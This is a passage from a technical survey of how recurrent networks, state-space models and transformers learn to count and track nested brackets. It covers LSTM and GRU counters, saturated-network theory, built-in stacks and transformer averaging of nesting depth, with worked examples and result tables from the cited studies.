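A GRU's new state is a weighted average of the old state and the candidate, with weights z and 1 − z. The candidate lies between −1 and 1, so a state that starts at 0 stays in that range. An LSTM can keep its old value in full while adding to it, because f and i can both be 1. A GRU has to reduce the weight on the old value to add anything new, and with saturated gates it can only keep a value or replace it. For the same reason, an LSTM variant that ties its gates, with i = 1 − f, can't count by adding to its full old value.

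A simple recurrent network can count if it uses ReLU, the function max(0, x), instead of tanh, because ReLU has no upper limit. One unit can tally the increments and another the decrements, and a classifier can compare the two. This is compatible with Korsky and Berwick's proof that ReLU networks of finite precision are no more powerful than finite-state machines. Their proof fixes the total number of bits per unit, whereas Weiss and colleagues in effect limit only the fractional part and let the integer part grow. The difference hardly matters in practice, because a unit stored as an ordinary 32-bit floating-point number can count in ones to 16,777,216.

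### Counters in trained LSTMs

To find out whether training produces such counters, Weiss and colleagues trained single-layer, 10-dimensional LSTMs and GRUs to accept or reject whole strings. They then tested the networks on larger values of n, and on sets of 1,000 strings in which the length of each run was within two of a common n. In these sets, n went up to 200 for a^n b^n and 150 for a^n b^n c^n.

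| Language | Largest n in training | Network | Where it fails | Accuracy on the 1,000 strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a^n b^n | 100 | LSTM | above n = 256 | 100% |
| a^n b^n | 100 | GRU | accepts one b too many above n = 38; rejects members above n = 198 | 87.0% |
| a^n b^n c^n | 50 | LSTM | accepts one b too many above n = 100; rejects members above n = 120 | 98.6% |
| a^n b^n c^n | 50 | GRU | accepts a^9 b^10 c^12; rejects members above n = 63 | 86.9% |

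Plots of the activations clearly show the LSTM using dedicated dimensions of its cell state to count on a string of 1,000 a's and 1,000 b's, although it misclassified the string. The LSTM for a^n b^n c^n had two counting dimensions, as in the textbook machine. No such dimension stood out in the GRUs. Some dimensions of the GRU for a^n b^n may have been counting within a limited range, but they became erratic after about 1,750 symbols. The plots alone do not show that the classifier depends on the LSTM's counting dimensions.

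The evidence on whether GRUs can learn to count is mixed. *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (Merrill, 2019) trained networks with only two hidden units to predict the next symbol in strings of the form a^n b^n c, with n between 5 and 1,000. On strings with n between 2,000 and 2,200, the simple recurrent network, the GRU and the LSTM all predicted at least 99.9% of symbols correctly, including every final c. Merrill suspects that the GRUs and simple networks in the earlier study failed because a single accept-or-reject label is a poor training signal, rather than because they lacked the memory.

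Merrill then added random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, to the state at each step. The LSTM's accuracy stayed at 99.9%, but the simple network's fell to 49.9% and the GRU's to 53.9%. The last two still predicted every final c, as one would expect from a network that predicts c after every b. Bounded units can evidently hold a large count, but small disturbances destroy it. The LSTM's count may not have been exact either, because an accuracy of 99.9% allows about four errors in each string of more than 4,000 symbols.

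### How counters drift

An LSTM whose gates are not fully saturated adds and subtracts slightly wrong amounts. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a cell that gains 0.99 on each a but loses only 0.98 on each b. After a^n b^n the cell should be at zero, but it is at

0.99n − 0.98n = 0.01n.

The error is 0.1 at n = 10 and 1 at n = 100. Suppose the network accepts a string when the cell is less than half a step (0.49) from zero. It then classifies a^n b^n correctly up to n = 48. It rejects a^100 b^100 but accepts a^100 b^101, because the extra b lowers the cell from 1 to 0.02. The trained LSTM made the same kind of mistake above n = 256, which would correspond to an error of about 0.002 per pair of symbols with the same threshold.

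A forget gate slightly below 1 instead removes a fixed share of the count at every step. Suppose f = 0.999 while the cell still gains or loses exactly 1 per symbol. After 1,000 a's the cell is at about 632, and after only 490 b's it is back at zero. The error grows with depth, so a string of 2,000 symbols that never goes deeper than two brackets would hardly be affected.

### Repeated turns and several counters

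A counter for a^n b^n changes direction only once, but in Dyck-1 the depth can rise and fall any number of times. Suzgun and colleagues tested whether LSTMs can keep count there too. They trained small networks on next-symbol-set prediction with strings of 2 to 50 symbols, then tested them on strings of 52 to 100. They scored a string as correct only if every prediction in it was right. The table gives the median accuracy over ten runs on the longer strings.

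| Language | Hidden units | Simple RNN | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 3 | 7.19% | 84.38% | 100% |
| Shuffle-2 | 4 | 2.75% | 93.12% | 99.35% |
| Shuffle-6 | 8 | 0.15% | 85.14% | 98.14% |
| Dyck-2 | 4 | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.20% |

In an LSTM trained on Shuffle-6, six of the eight cells each tracked the depth of one bracket type. One hidden unit was enough for Dyck-1, and two for Shuffle-2.

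The comparison between Shuffle-2 and Dyck-2 is unusually clean, because Suzgun and colleagues generated the strings for both with the same Dyck-2 grammar and changed only the prediction targets. The LSTM could therefore predict targets that depend on two counts, but not targets that depend on the order of the open brackets. However, no brackets crossed in the Shuffle-2 data, so the experiment did not test the strings that distinguish the two languages. The Dyck-2 result also does not set a limit for LSTMs in general, since larger ones do much better when nesting depth is bounded.

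*Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs* (El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde, 2022) repeated the Dyck-1 experiment with one-unit networks and tested them on 100 strings of 1,000 symbols. None of the ten LSTMs got any string entirely right. Their first error came after about 917 symbols on average, compared with about 473 for the GRUs. One ReLU network got 4% of the strings right, but ReLU networks were generally less reliable, and many failed to learn the task.

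A late first error is weaker evidence of accurate counting than it seems. The network only has to tell from the count whether the depth is zero, so the count can be wrong for hundreds of symbols before it causes a mistake. To observe drift in the count more directly, El-Naggar and colleagues used strings that open 500 brackets and then close them all. Most LSTMs failed shortly before the 1,000th symbol, which suggests that their counters reached zero too early. GRUs failed soon after the closing brackets began. ReLU networks failed mostly at the 1,000th symbol, as they would if each closing bracket subtracted slightly too little. LSTMs and GRUs also did better on strings whose depth rose and fell but stayed shallower, as expected if they lose part of the count at each step.

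### Saturated networks as automata

Merrill made the idea of a fully saturated network precise by multiplying every weight by a number N and letting N grow without limit. If M is a network with weights θ, its saturated version is

sat-M(x) = lim (N → ∞) of M(x) with weights Nθ.

In a saturated network, every sigmoid outputs 0 or 1 and every tanh outputs −1 or 1, apart from borderline cases, so the network becomes a discrete machine. With k units, a saturated simple network has at most 2^k states. A saturated GRU has at most 3^k, because each unit is at −1, 1 or its starting value of 0. Neither limit depends on the length of the string, so both networks are finite-state machines.

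In a saturated LSTM, each step multiplies a cell by 0 or 1 and then adds −1, 0 or 1. After n symbols, a cell can have at most 2n + 1 different values, and k cells at most (2n + 1)^k combinations. The number of combinations grows at the rate of a counter machine, which is too slow for Dyck-2. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) makes the same comparison in bits of memory, which stay constant for saturated simple recurrent networks and GRUs, grow with the logarithm of n for LSTMs, and grow in proportion to n for networks with an added stack.

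A saturated LSTM closely resembles a textbook counter machine but is not identical to it. *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata* (2020) notes that the LSTM compares its counters with thresholds, so it can check whether a count is at most 5, while the classical machine can only check whether a count is zero.

In an LSTM, the count can also influence the next update, because the gates receive h(t−1). In *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures*, Merrill, Weiss and colleagues (2020) construct an LSTM whose input gate closes when the symbol is b and the counter is at zero, so the counter never goes negative. They contrast this with the QRNN, a faster relative of the LSTM whose gates depend only on the last few symbols. A QRNN can add to and subtract from its counter, but it cannot make the update depend on whether the counter is at zero.

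A network must detect when the a's and b's balance, and remember it, to recognise the language of strings that begin with a^n b^n, for some n above zero, and continue in any way. Merrill and colleagues prove that a saturated one-layer QRNN cannot recognise this language, however powerful the classifier that reads its final state. They take a string in the language and move one b from the first run of b's to the second. If all the runs are long, the QRNN makes the same additions and subtractions in a different order and ends in the same state, but the new string no longer begins with a^n b^n. A two-layer QRNN can recognise the language because its second layer can read the first layer's counter.

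They also trained ordinary, unsaturated networks on strings of 64 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 2,048. In the corrected results, the LSTM and the two-layer QRNN reached similar accuracy at every length, and the one-layer QRNN did worse. So the theory of saturated networks predicted which trained networks would do better, even though none of them was exactly saturated.

To recognize Dyck-1 fully, a network must also use its count to reject strings such as `())(`, in which the depth falls below zero. Suzgun et al. and El-Naggar et al. used only legal strings in their experiments, so they did not test whether LSTMs learn to do this.

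### Why training stops short of an exact counter

El-Naggar and colleagues rarely found saturated activations in their LSTMs. One likely reason is the shape of the sigmoid. A gate value f of 0.999 requires an input of about 6.9, and each further 9 after the decimal point requires another 2.3. The slope of the sigmoid, f(1 − f), is about 0.001 at f = 0.999, so the training signal that pushes the gate towards 1 becomes very weak. LSTMs with lower validation loss tended to count correctly for longer, but the loss fell more slowly as training went on.

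ReLU networks have no gates to saturate, but they also fail to learn the exact solution. A one-unit linear network, h(t) = u·h(t−1) + w, counts exactly only if u = 1 and the values of w for opening and closing brackets are equal and opposite. *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences* (2023) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for counting in linear networks and compares them with trained weights. The trained weights did not fully meet the conditions, though they came close, and closer when the training sequences were longer.

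In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024), Lan, Chemla and Katzir argue that the training objective is at fault. They built an LSTM with three hidden units that handles a^n b^n correctly for every n. One cell holds the number of a's minus the number of b's, and the other two hold the constant 1, which the output layer needs. Gate biases of 127 bring the forget and input gates so close to 1 that a computer rounds them to exactly 1.

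For comparison, Lan and colleagues trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations, varying the amount of data, the starting weights, the regularisation (a penalty for large weights, meant to prevent overfitting) and the stopping rule. They chose the network with the lowest loss on held-out strings. Its training strings went up to n = 21, and it was correct up to n = 72. At n = 73 it began to predict the end of the string one b too early. One cell clearly counted, but its value did not rise all the way to 73 and ended slightly below zero.

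The training loss gave hardly any reason to prefer the exact counter. On the training data, the hand-built and the trained network both had an average loss of 0.358. Another network, trained without early stopping, reached 0.357 but was right on only 65% of the predictable symbols in strings up to n = 1,500, compared with 77% for the best trained network and 100% for the hand-built one. A network can lower its training loss by fitting chance frequencies in a finite sample, but not by being exact at n = 1,000. The usual penalties also work against the exact counter, because L1 regularisation penalises the absolute size of the weights and L2 their squares, so both heavily penalise the large weights that saturate the gates.

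Lan and colleagues propose minimum description length as the objective instead. It adds the bits needed to write down the network to the bits needed to encode the data with the network's help. They write each weight as a fraction, so 127 takes fewer bits than an arbitrary value such as 1117/50,000. The hand-built network scored about 3,900 on this measure and the trained one about 5,900, where lower is better. The hand-built network also had the lowest score in the part of the weight space they searched around it. They could search only a small part of the space, so a worse counter with a better score might exist elsewhere.

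The main practical obstacle is that this objective is not differentiable, which rules out ordinary gradient descent. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021) optimised it directly and obtained small networks for a^n b^n and a^n b^n c^n, among other languages. The networks were simple enough to be formally proved correct on inputs of any length. Training without gradient descent can therefore find exact counters, though the networks it found here were not LSTMs.

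Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, tested whether networks that start with an exact solution keep it when training continues under different objectives. With an evolutionary search that could change both weights and connections, test loss on Dyck-1 ended 0.1% above the theoretical optimum under minimum description length, 7.5% under L1, 10.7% under L2 and 15.1% with no penalty. When only the weights could change, the figures for L1, L2 and no penalty fell to between 1.1% and 1.3%, so much of the increase in loss came from the freedom to add connections. Gradient descent with the standard objectives also moved networks away from the exact solution. On Dyck-2, even minimum description length replaced the exact network with a much smaller one whose test loss was 2% above the optimum.

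### State-space models

State-space models are recurrent networks with a simpler update, which lets them process all the positions of a training string in parallel. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, write one layer as

h(t) = A(x(t))·h(t−1) + B(x(t)),

where A acts as a gate and B as an increment, and both depend only on the layer's current input. To count brackets, a layer sets A to 1 for every symbol and B to +1 or −1. Sarrof and colleagues use this to prove that state-space models can do next-symbol-set prediction for Dyck-1, the shuffle languages, a^n b^n and a^n b^n c^n. They include the QRNN among these models, and its weakness carries over: a layer cannot adjust its updates to its own count, although a higher layer can respond to it.

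Sarrof and colleagues also trained Mamba, a state-space model from 2023, on strings of up to 50 symbols. It learned the counter languages perfectly at those lengths. On strings of 51 to 100 symbols it did worse than transformers had done in an earlier study, while LSTMs were perfect. But on many finite-state languages, Mamba stayed perfect on the longer strings. Sarrof and colleagues suggest this is because a counter needs values that grow with the string, whereas the constructions they give for those finite-state languages keep all values within fixed bounds. Leakage may also contribute, since a gate computed with a sigmoid never quite reaches 1, as in an LSTM.

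A network that can count without limit cannot necessarily tell odd counts from even ones. A layer could track parity by setting A to −1 for each 1 in the input, which flips the sign of h. But the models Sarrof and colleagues surveyed either did not allow negative gates or used the same gate for every symbol. They prove that a model with no negative gates, such as Mamba, cannot recognise parity at all lengths. A layer in such a model can still hold the number of 1s, but the layers above it would have to compute whether an arbitrarily large number is odd or even.

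Sarrof and colleagues also show how a counter can help with several bracket types when depth is limited. The first layer of their construction counts the depth, and the second uses that depth as an address to store the most recent opening bracket at each depth. A two-layer Mamba trained on Dyck-(8, 10) was almost perfect on strings of 700 to 1,400 symbols, longer than any in its training data. Sarrof and colleagues did not examine whether the model had learned this method.

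## Stacks in recurrent networks

No fixed number of counters can recognise Dyck-2, so a recurrent network that handles two bracket types has to remember the order of its open brackets, and it can store that order only in its hidden state. The hidden state can hold a stack as the digits of a single number, or as separate groups of units, one for each open bracket.

### A stack in a single number

In 1992 Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag encoded a stack of two symbols as a fraction written in base 4. The most recent bracket takes the first place after the point, with the digit 1 for `(` and 3 for `[`. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages*, set out the operations. If g is the number and an empty stack is 0, they are:

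- push `(`: g becomes g/4 + 1/4
- push `[`: g becomes g/4 + 3/4
- pop `(`: g becomes 4g − 1
- pop `[`: g becomes 4g − 3
- read the top: compute 4g − 2 and clip it to the range from 0 to 1, which gives 0 for `(` and 1 for `[`

Reading `([` takes g from 0 to 0.25 and then to 0.8125. Now 4g − 2 is 1.25, which clips to 1, so the top is `[`. A `]` then brings g back to 0.25. The encoding never uses the digits 0 and 2, so g is between 0.25 and 0.5 whenever `(` is on top, and between 0.75 and 1 whenever `[` is. The gap between these ranges lets one unit read the top, however many brackets lie below it.

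A stack stored in a single number g is limited by that number's precision. Each push moves the older digits two binary places to the right, and Weiss and colleagues estimate that a 32-bit number has room for roughly 15 pushes of the form g/4 + 1/4. After that, rounding erases the brackets at the bottom of the stack. Each pop also multiplies any error in g by four, so an error of one millionth grows to about 1 after ten pops.

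Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that a recurrent network with ReLU units and unlimited precision can simulate any deterministic stack machine, meaning one with at most one possible move at each step. For each symbol, the network computes what the stack would be after a push, after a pop and with no change, then sets two of the three results to zero. This takes five layers of computation per symbol, whereas a standard recurrent network has one. The precision required grows only with nesting depth, so a network with fixed precision could still process strings of any length if their nesting is bounded.

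### A slot for each open bracket

Hewitt and colleagues avoid the precision problem by giving each open bracket its own group of units, called a slot. Their networks generate Dyck-(k, m), meaning they give every legal next symbol at least a threshold probability and every illegal one less. The hidden state has m slots. In the simplest version, each slot has k units. One unit is on to show the bracket's type, and all k are zero when the slot is empty.

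In their simple recurrent network, the top of the stack is always in slot 1. A push shifts every slot down by one and writes the new bracket into slot 1, and a pop shifts every slot up by one. Each shift is multiplication by a fixed matrix, but a simple recurrent network has only one recurrent matrix, which it applies regardless of the symbol. The construction therefore keeps two copies of the memory, which takes 2mk units. At every step, the network computes the pushed version in one half and the popped version in the other. The current symbol switches off the wrong half by adding a large negative number to the input of each of its units. The next step can read from both halves because the one switched off contributes nothing.

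An LSTM needs only mk, because its gates can choose which slots to change. Here the bottom of the stack is in slot 1 and the top moves. The candidate value offers the new bracket to all the slots, but the input gate opens only at the first free one. To pop, the forget gate closes at the top slot and at the empty slots after it. The output gate lets only the top slot through to the hidden state. For the string `[([])` and m = 3, the steps are:

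| Symbol read | Input gate open at | Forget gate closed at | Slots 1, 2, 3 | Visible in h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[` | slot 1 | none | `[` , empty, empty | `[` |
| `(` | slot 2 | none | `[` , `(` , empty | `(` |
| `[` | slot 3 | none | `[` , `(` , `[` | `[` |
| `]` | none | slot 3 | `[` , `(` , empty | `(` |
| `)` | none | slots 2 and 3 | `[` , empty, empty | `[` |

The output layer allows a closing bracket if its partner is visible in h, an opening bracket if slot m is empty, and the end of the string if every slot is empty.

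One unit per bracket type is wasteful when k is large, since log₂ k binary digits are enough to number k types. But the output layer is linear and cannot distinguish 01 from 11 by the 1 in the second place, because both codes have it. Hewitt and colleagues therefore store each code together with its negation, so 01 becomes 0110 and 11 becomes 1100. The output layer can then count the places where a stored code matches each candidate, and only the right candidate matches in all of them. With some extra constant units, a slot takes 3⌈log₂ k⌉ − 1 units, and the whole LSTM takes 3m⌈log₂ k⌉ − m. For 100,000 bracket types and a depth of 3, that is 150 units. The general-purpose method, which uses a hidden unit for each combination of state and symbol, would need about 10^20.

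No recurrent network can do this with far fewer units. The Myhill–Nerode lower bound for d units of p bits is 2^(dp) ≥ k^m, so d must be at least (m log₂ k)/p. For fixed precision, this minimum and the number of units in the construction both grow in proportion to m log k, so they differ only by a constant factor. In the example, storing the open brackets alone takes about 50 bits.

### What would favour the stack description

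A bounded stack is also a finite-state machine. For Dyck-(2, 3), a network could learn the 15 possible stack contents as unrelated states, with a separate transition for each symbol. Under the stronger stack hypothesis, the network uses the same push and pop operations regardless of the stack's contents or depth, so it should also work on contents that never occurred in training.

Hewitt and colleagues trained LSTMs as language models, using exactly the size their construction requires, on strings with 2, 8, 32 or 128 bracket types and a maximum depth of 3 or 5. The test strings were up to twice as long as the longest training strings. A prediction counted as correct if the model gave the right type more than 80% of the probability it assigned to closing brackets, and the score weighted short and long distances between matching brackets equally. After training on 20 million symbols, the error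 was below 0.01% in every configuration.

With 128 bracket types and a depth of 5, there are over 34 billion possible stack contents. The training data included about 0.03% of these, and only 31% of the stack contents that appear in the test data. The LSTMs therefore cannot have learned an unrelated state for each possible stack content. Hewitt and colleagues speculate that the LSTMs perform stack-like operations, but they did not examine the networks' internals.

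Their result is weaker evidence that the operations are the same at every depth, because every depth in the test data had also occurred in training. An LSTM could have learned five separate memories, one per depth, each with its own rules for writing and erasing. It would still handle new combinations correctly. A sharper test would keep certain bracket types out of certain depths during training, or leave some depths out of training entirely.

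### Inside LSTMs trained on two bracket types

In *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars*, Sennhauser and Berwick (2018) left some nesting depths out of training. Their LSTMs read part of a Dyck-2 string of 100 symbols and predicted the type of the next closing bracket. With 50 hidden units, the error rate was 0.38%. They then trained networks only on cases where the deepest nesting between the opening bracket and its partner was an odd number. If a network used the same push and pop operations at every depth, even depths should have been about as easy. With ten hidden units, which gave the best generalisation, the error on even depths was on average 5.9 times the error on odd depths. Networks trained only on shallower cases did much worse on deeper ones, or failed to generalise at all.

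The number of hidden units needed to keep the error below 5% also grew exponentially with depth. For a stack made of slots, it would grow only in proportion to depth. Training might miss an efficient solution even if one exists. Hewitt and colleagues' LSTMs did well with few units, though at depths of no more than 5.

The contents of the hidden state look more like a stack. Sennhauser and Berwick froze the trained network and trained a decoder to recover earlier brackets from its state. If the fourth-to-last bracket was still open, the decoder got its type wrong less than 1.8% of the time. If it was already closed, the error was 33%, where guessing would give 50%. The LSTM kept the brackets that could still matter and soon discarded the rest. Depth was harder to recover, and with 50 units the estimate was off by 1.34 on average. This isn't strong evidence against a stack, because a network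 that only has to predict the next closing bracket doesn't need the depth.

Bhattamishra and colleagues trained LSTMs to predict the set of possible next symbols, a task that requires the network to detect an empty stack. A small non-linear probe recovered the depth perfectly from an LSTM's cell state. Their LSTMs also did far better on Dyck-2 than those of Suzgun and colleagues, which Bhattamishra and colleagues attributed to a more extensive search for good training settings. The table shows the share of strings in which every prediction was right, after training on strings of up to 50 symbols.

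| Nesting | 2–50 symbols | 52–100 symbols | 102–150 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on depth | 99.5% | 75.1% | not tested |
| Depth at most 10 | 99.9% | 99.6% | 96.0% |

Making strings longer without making them deeper reduced accuracy only slightly, as expected if depth uses up the memory. Accuracy fell gradually when networks trained on strings up to depth 15 were tested on deeper ones. One trained LSTM could generate all 1,619 Dyck-2 strings of up to ten symbols, and no others.

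Bhattamishra and colleagues also used linear classifiers to read out the top ten stack elements from an LSTM, and the classifiers worked on strings up to three times as long as those in training. But they trained the classifiers and the LSTM together, which pushed the LSTM to store the elements in a readable form. An LSTM trained only to predict brackets might store them differently or not at all. Bhattamishra and colleagues concede that the exact mechanism is unclear. Neither study changed the stored brackets to test whether the predictions would change accordingly.

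Some smaller recurrent networks seem to have learned a version of the single-number encoding. Sennhauser and Berwick cite earlier work in which networks trained on copying and palindromes developed a fractal code similar to a binary expansion of the input. In *Learning the Dynamics of Embedded Clauses*, Bodén and Blair also found that recurrent networks can learn stack-like dynamics from simple sequence prediction, and that their solutions are of two main types.

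### Memory stored by magnitude

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) show how such a code can be spread over many units. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, they trained GRUs to read up to nine symbols from an alphabet of 30 and then repeat them in order. This task needs a queue, since the first symbol in is the first out.

In the smallest networks, the gates that admit new input all closed together, gradually, over the course of the sequence. Each symbol had the same direction in the hidden state wherever it occurred, but its magnitude was smaller at later positions, so the first symbol dominated the output. After producing that symbol and receiving it back as input, the network could subtract its contribution, which exposed the next symbol. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion.

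They tested the idea by changing the final hidden state to try to make the network repeat a different sequence. For the onion hypothesis, they subtracted a learned vector for the old symbol and added one for the new symbol, both scaled according to the symbol's position. For two rival hypotheses, they swapped subspaces (sets of directions) that held either the symbol at one position or a pair of neighbouring symbols. The table shows how often the output exactly matched the intended sequence.

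| Hidden units | Subspace for each position | Subspace for each pair | Scale for each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The large networks thus had something like slots, but the small ones did not. The onion intervention also worked on the large networks, probably because their gates closed in sequence too and a set of different scales can imitate that pattern. A successful intervention can therefore be consistent with more than one account of how a network stores its memory.

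Csordás and colleagues note that an onion code suits retrieval in forward or reverse order, but not access to arbitrary positions. A stack needs only reverse order. For brackets, though, the newest item would have to be the largest, so each push would have to shrink everything already stored, as g/4 does. It is an open question whether GRUs trained on Dyck-2 learn this. Ordinary probes could miss it, because neither linear probes nor small non-linear ones could decode the whole sequence from the 64-unit networks.

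### Networks with a built-in stack

Researchers can attach a stack to a recurrent network instead of hoping that one will emerge during training. An ordinary push or pop either happens fully or not at all, which gives gradient descent nothing to adjust, so these networks use a differentiable stack that can partly push and partly pop. In the version by Armand Joulin and Tomas Mikolov (2015), the network gives each operation a weight, and the new stack is the weighted average of the stacks that the operations would produce. If a push has weight 0.9 and a pop 0.1, the new top is 0.9 times the new value plus 0.1 times the old second entry.

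Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages*, added a stack of this kind to a simple recurrent network with eight hidden units. They trained it on Dyck-2 strings of up to 50 symbols and tested it on strings of 52 to 100. In each of ten runs, the network made no prediction errors on at least 99.96% of the test strings, while the median for an ordinary LSTM of the same size was about 1%. For six bracket types, they had to use 12 hidden units and widen each stack entry from one number to five, which gave a median of 99.99%.

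They also plotted the memory of a related network with a fixed-size memory and more operations. The network shifted its memory one way for opening brackets and the other way for closing ones, and a distinctive value of about 0.45 marked the bottom of the stack. This network appears to have used its memory as a stack.

*Context-Free Transductions with Neural Stacks* (Hao, Merrill and colleagues, 2018) tested a design in which each stack entry has a strength between 0 and 1. A push adds an entry with a chosen strength, a pop removes strength from the top downwards, and reading combines the top entries up to a total strength of 1. The controller, which operates the stack, was either an LSTM or a single linear layer with no memory of its own. The tasks included reversing a string and predicting closing brackets in Dyck-2 strings. The table gives median accuracy on strings longer than those in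 training.

| Task | Controller | With stack | Without stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Linear | 100% | not tested |
| Reversal | LSTM | 71.0% | 68.6% |
| Closing brackets | Linear | 80.3% | 60.5% |
| Closing brackets | LSTM | 86.8% | 85.8% |

On reversal, the linear controller pushed a copy of each symbol and then popped all the copies, as a textbook machine would. On brackets, it never popped and instead used the top of the stack as general-purpose memory, which was enough to beat a network without a stack but not to solve the task. The LSTM controller gained almost nothing from the stack on either task, and on reversal it pushed and popped at the same rate throughout, whatever the input.

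Hao and colleagues blame the training data, in which few examples require full use of a stack. Almost 44% of the opening brackets were closed by the very next symbol, so crude rules often work. An LSTM without a stack also reached 100% on brackets of the training lengths, so adding a stack could not improve accuracy there. In Suzgun and colleagues' experiment, the plain LSTM got only about half of the training strings right, which left room for a stack to help. This difference may explain why Suzgun and colleagues' networks learned to use the stack and Hao and colleagues' did not.

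### Stack attention

*Stack Attention* (DuSell and Chiang, 2023) extends differentiable stacks to transformers by using one in place of a layer's usual attention step. Each position supplies a vector to push and weights for the stack operations, and receives the expected top of the stack. That expectation is an average over all possible sequences of pushes and pops up to that point, whereas standard attention averages over earlier positions.

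Their simpler variant uses Joulin and Mikolov's stack. The other simulates a nondeterministic stack machine, which can follow several courses of action at once. Dyck-2 does not need this, but some context-free languages do. In the language of strings followed by their mirror image, for instance, nothing marks the middle, so a machine reading from left to right cannot determine when to switch from pushing to popping. The nondeterministic variant tracks every possible midpoint.

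Transformers with this variant consistently beat standard ones on context-free languages, including one designed to be as hard to parse as any other. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, stack attention lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 4.3 points when the number of parameters was limited. However, the nondeterministic stack is slower. On parallel hardware, the time for standard attention grows with the logarithm of the string's length, while the time for the nondeterministic stack, as implemented, grows with the square of the length.

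*StackTrans* (2025) adds a stack of hidden states to a transformer, and *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) combines differentiable stacks with simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers. *A Transformer with Stack Attention* (2024) uses the term "stack attention" for a different mechanism from DuSell and Chiang's. Its weights apply to the earlier symbols themselves and indicate which one is on top of the stack, so on a bracket string they should be highest on the most recent bracket still open.

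## How transformers measure nesting depth by averaging

A transformer cannot carry a counter from one symbol to the next, so it has to compute the nesting depth from scratch at every position. A single attention head can do most of this computation by averaging over the symbols so far.

### Depth divided by position

Suppose a head's keys are all zero. Every available position then gets the same score, so at position i the head gives each of the i symbols a weight of 1/i, and its output is the plain average of their values. If opening brackets have the value +1 and closing brackets −1, the values add up to the depth, and the output is

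(v(1) + v(2) + … + v(i)) / i = depth / i.

Here is the result for `[([])`, ignoring the difference between bracket types:

| Symbol | Value | Depth | Position | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[` | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `(` | +1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| `[` | +1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| `]` | −1 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| `)` | −1 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

Dividing the depth by the position doesn't change its sign, so the output is positive while a bracket is open, zero when all brackets are closed, and negative if there have been too many closing brackets. This is enough for next-symbol-set prediction on Dyck-1, because an opening bracket is always legal, a closing bracket is legal when the output is positive, and the string may end when it is zero.

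The output is the depth divided by the position, so the network also needs the position to recover the depth. An output of 0.5, for example, could mean depth 2 at position 4 or depth 50 at position 100. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of hand-built transformer mechanisms, describes a way to do this using a special start symbol at the beginning of every string. A second head gives the start symbol the value 1 and everything else 0, so its output at position i is 1/(i + 1). The first head gives the start symbol the value 0, so its output becomes depth/(i + 1). Dividing the first head's output by the second's gives the depth.

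Transformer layers have no direct way to divide one number by another, but layer normalisation can do something equivalent. This standard component subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. If the four entries are the two averages and their negatives, the position cancels out, and at depth d the result is

√(2/(d² + 1)) × (d, 1, −d, −1).

At depth 2 this is about (1.26, 0.63, −1.26, −0.63) at every position. Each depth therefore has a fixed code, which later layers can use, for example, to find a matching bracket.

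### Small signals on long strings

A depth of 1 produces an output of 0.2 at position 5, about 0.01 at position 101 and about 0.001 at position 1,001. The network's numerical precision therefore limits how long a string it can handle. Bhattamishra and colleagues point out that this limit is generous, because the maximum length grows exponentially with the number of bits. Ten binary places are enough to distinguish a depth of 1 from 0 up to about position 1,000.

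Turning the small number into a clear yes or no is harder. A feed-forward layer computes a continuous function, so its output has to climb from 0 to 1 over some interval and cannot jump as soon as the input rises above zero. If that interval ends at 0.01, a depth of 1 produces an output of 1 up to position 100 but only about 0.5 near position 200. For a clear answer on all strings of up to n symbols, the interval must be no wider than 1/n, so the weights must depend on the maximum length.

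Layer normalisation can amplify the signal instead, since it turns both (0.2, −0.2) and (0.001, −0.001) into (1, −1). But it rescales the whole vector at once, so a large entry elsewhere would keep the small ones small. In the version Yang and colleagues describe, a feed-forward layer first clips every entry to the same tiny size. Real implementations also add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 0.00001, the code for depth 2 starts to shrink noticeably around position 500.

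The head also has to weight all brackets almost equally. Suppose it gives opening brackets 2% more weight than closing ones. After 50 of each, the depth is zero but the head outputs 0.0099, which is what a head with equal weights would output for a depth of 1 at position 101. An LSTM that added 1.02 for each opening bracket and subtracted 1 for each closing one would also be off by one at this point. Averaging divides the count and the error by the same number, so it does not make this kind of drift worse, but later layers receive a much smaller number.

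### Checking a whole string

A network that classifies whole strings must also detect whether the depth was negative at any earlier point. The string `(())()` is balanced and `())(()` is not, but both contain the same numbers of opening and closing brackets and end in the same symbol. A one-layer transformer without position encodings (vectors that mark each position) therefore gives the same output at the end of both.

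The Dyck-1 recogniser in *The Transformer Cookbook* has two layers. The first uses averaging to compute depth divided by position, and its feed-forward part turns the results into error signals by replacing positive values with zero and making negative values positive. The second layer averages the error signals. For `())(`, the first layer's averages are 1, 0, −0.33 and 0, so the error signals are 0, 0, 0.33 and 0, and their average at the last position is 0.083. A string is balanced if and only if the average error and the depth are both zero at its last position.

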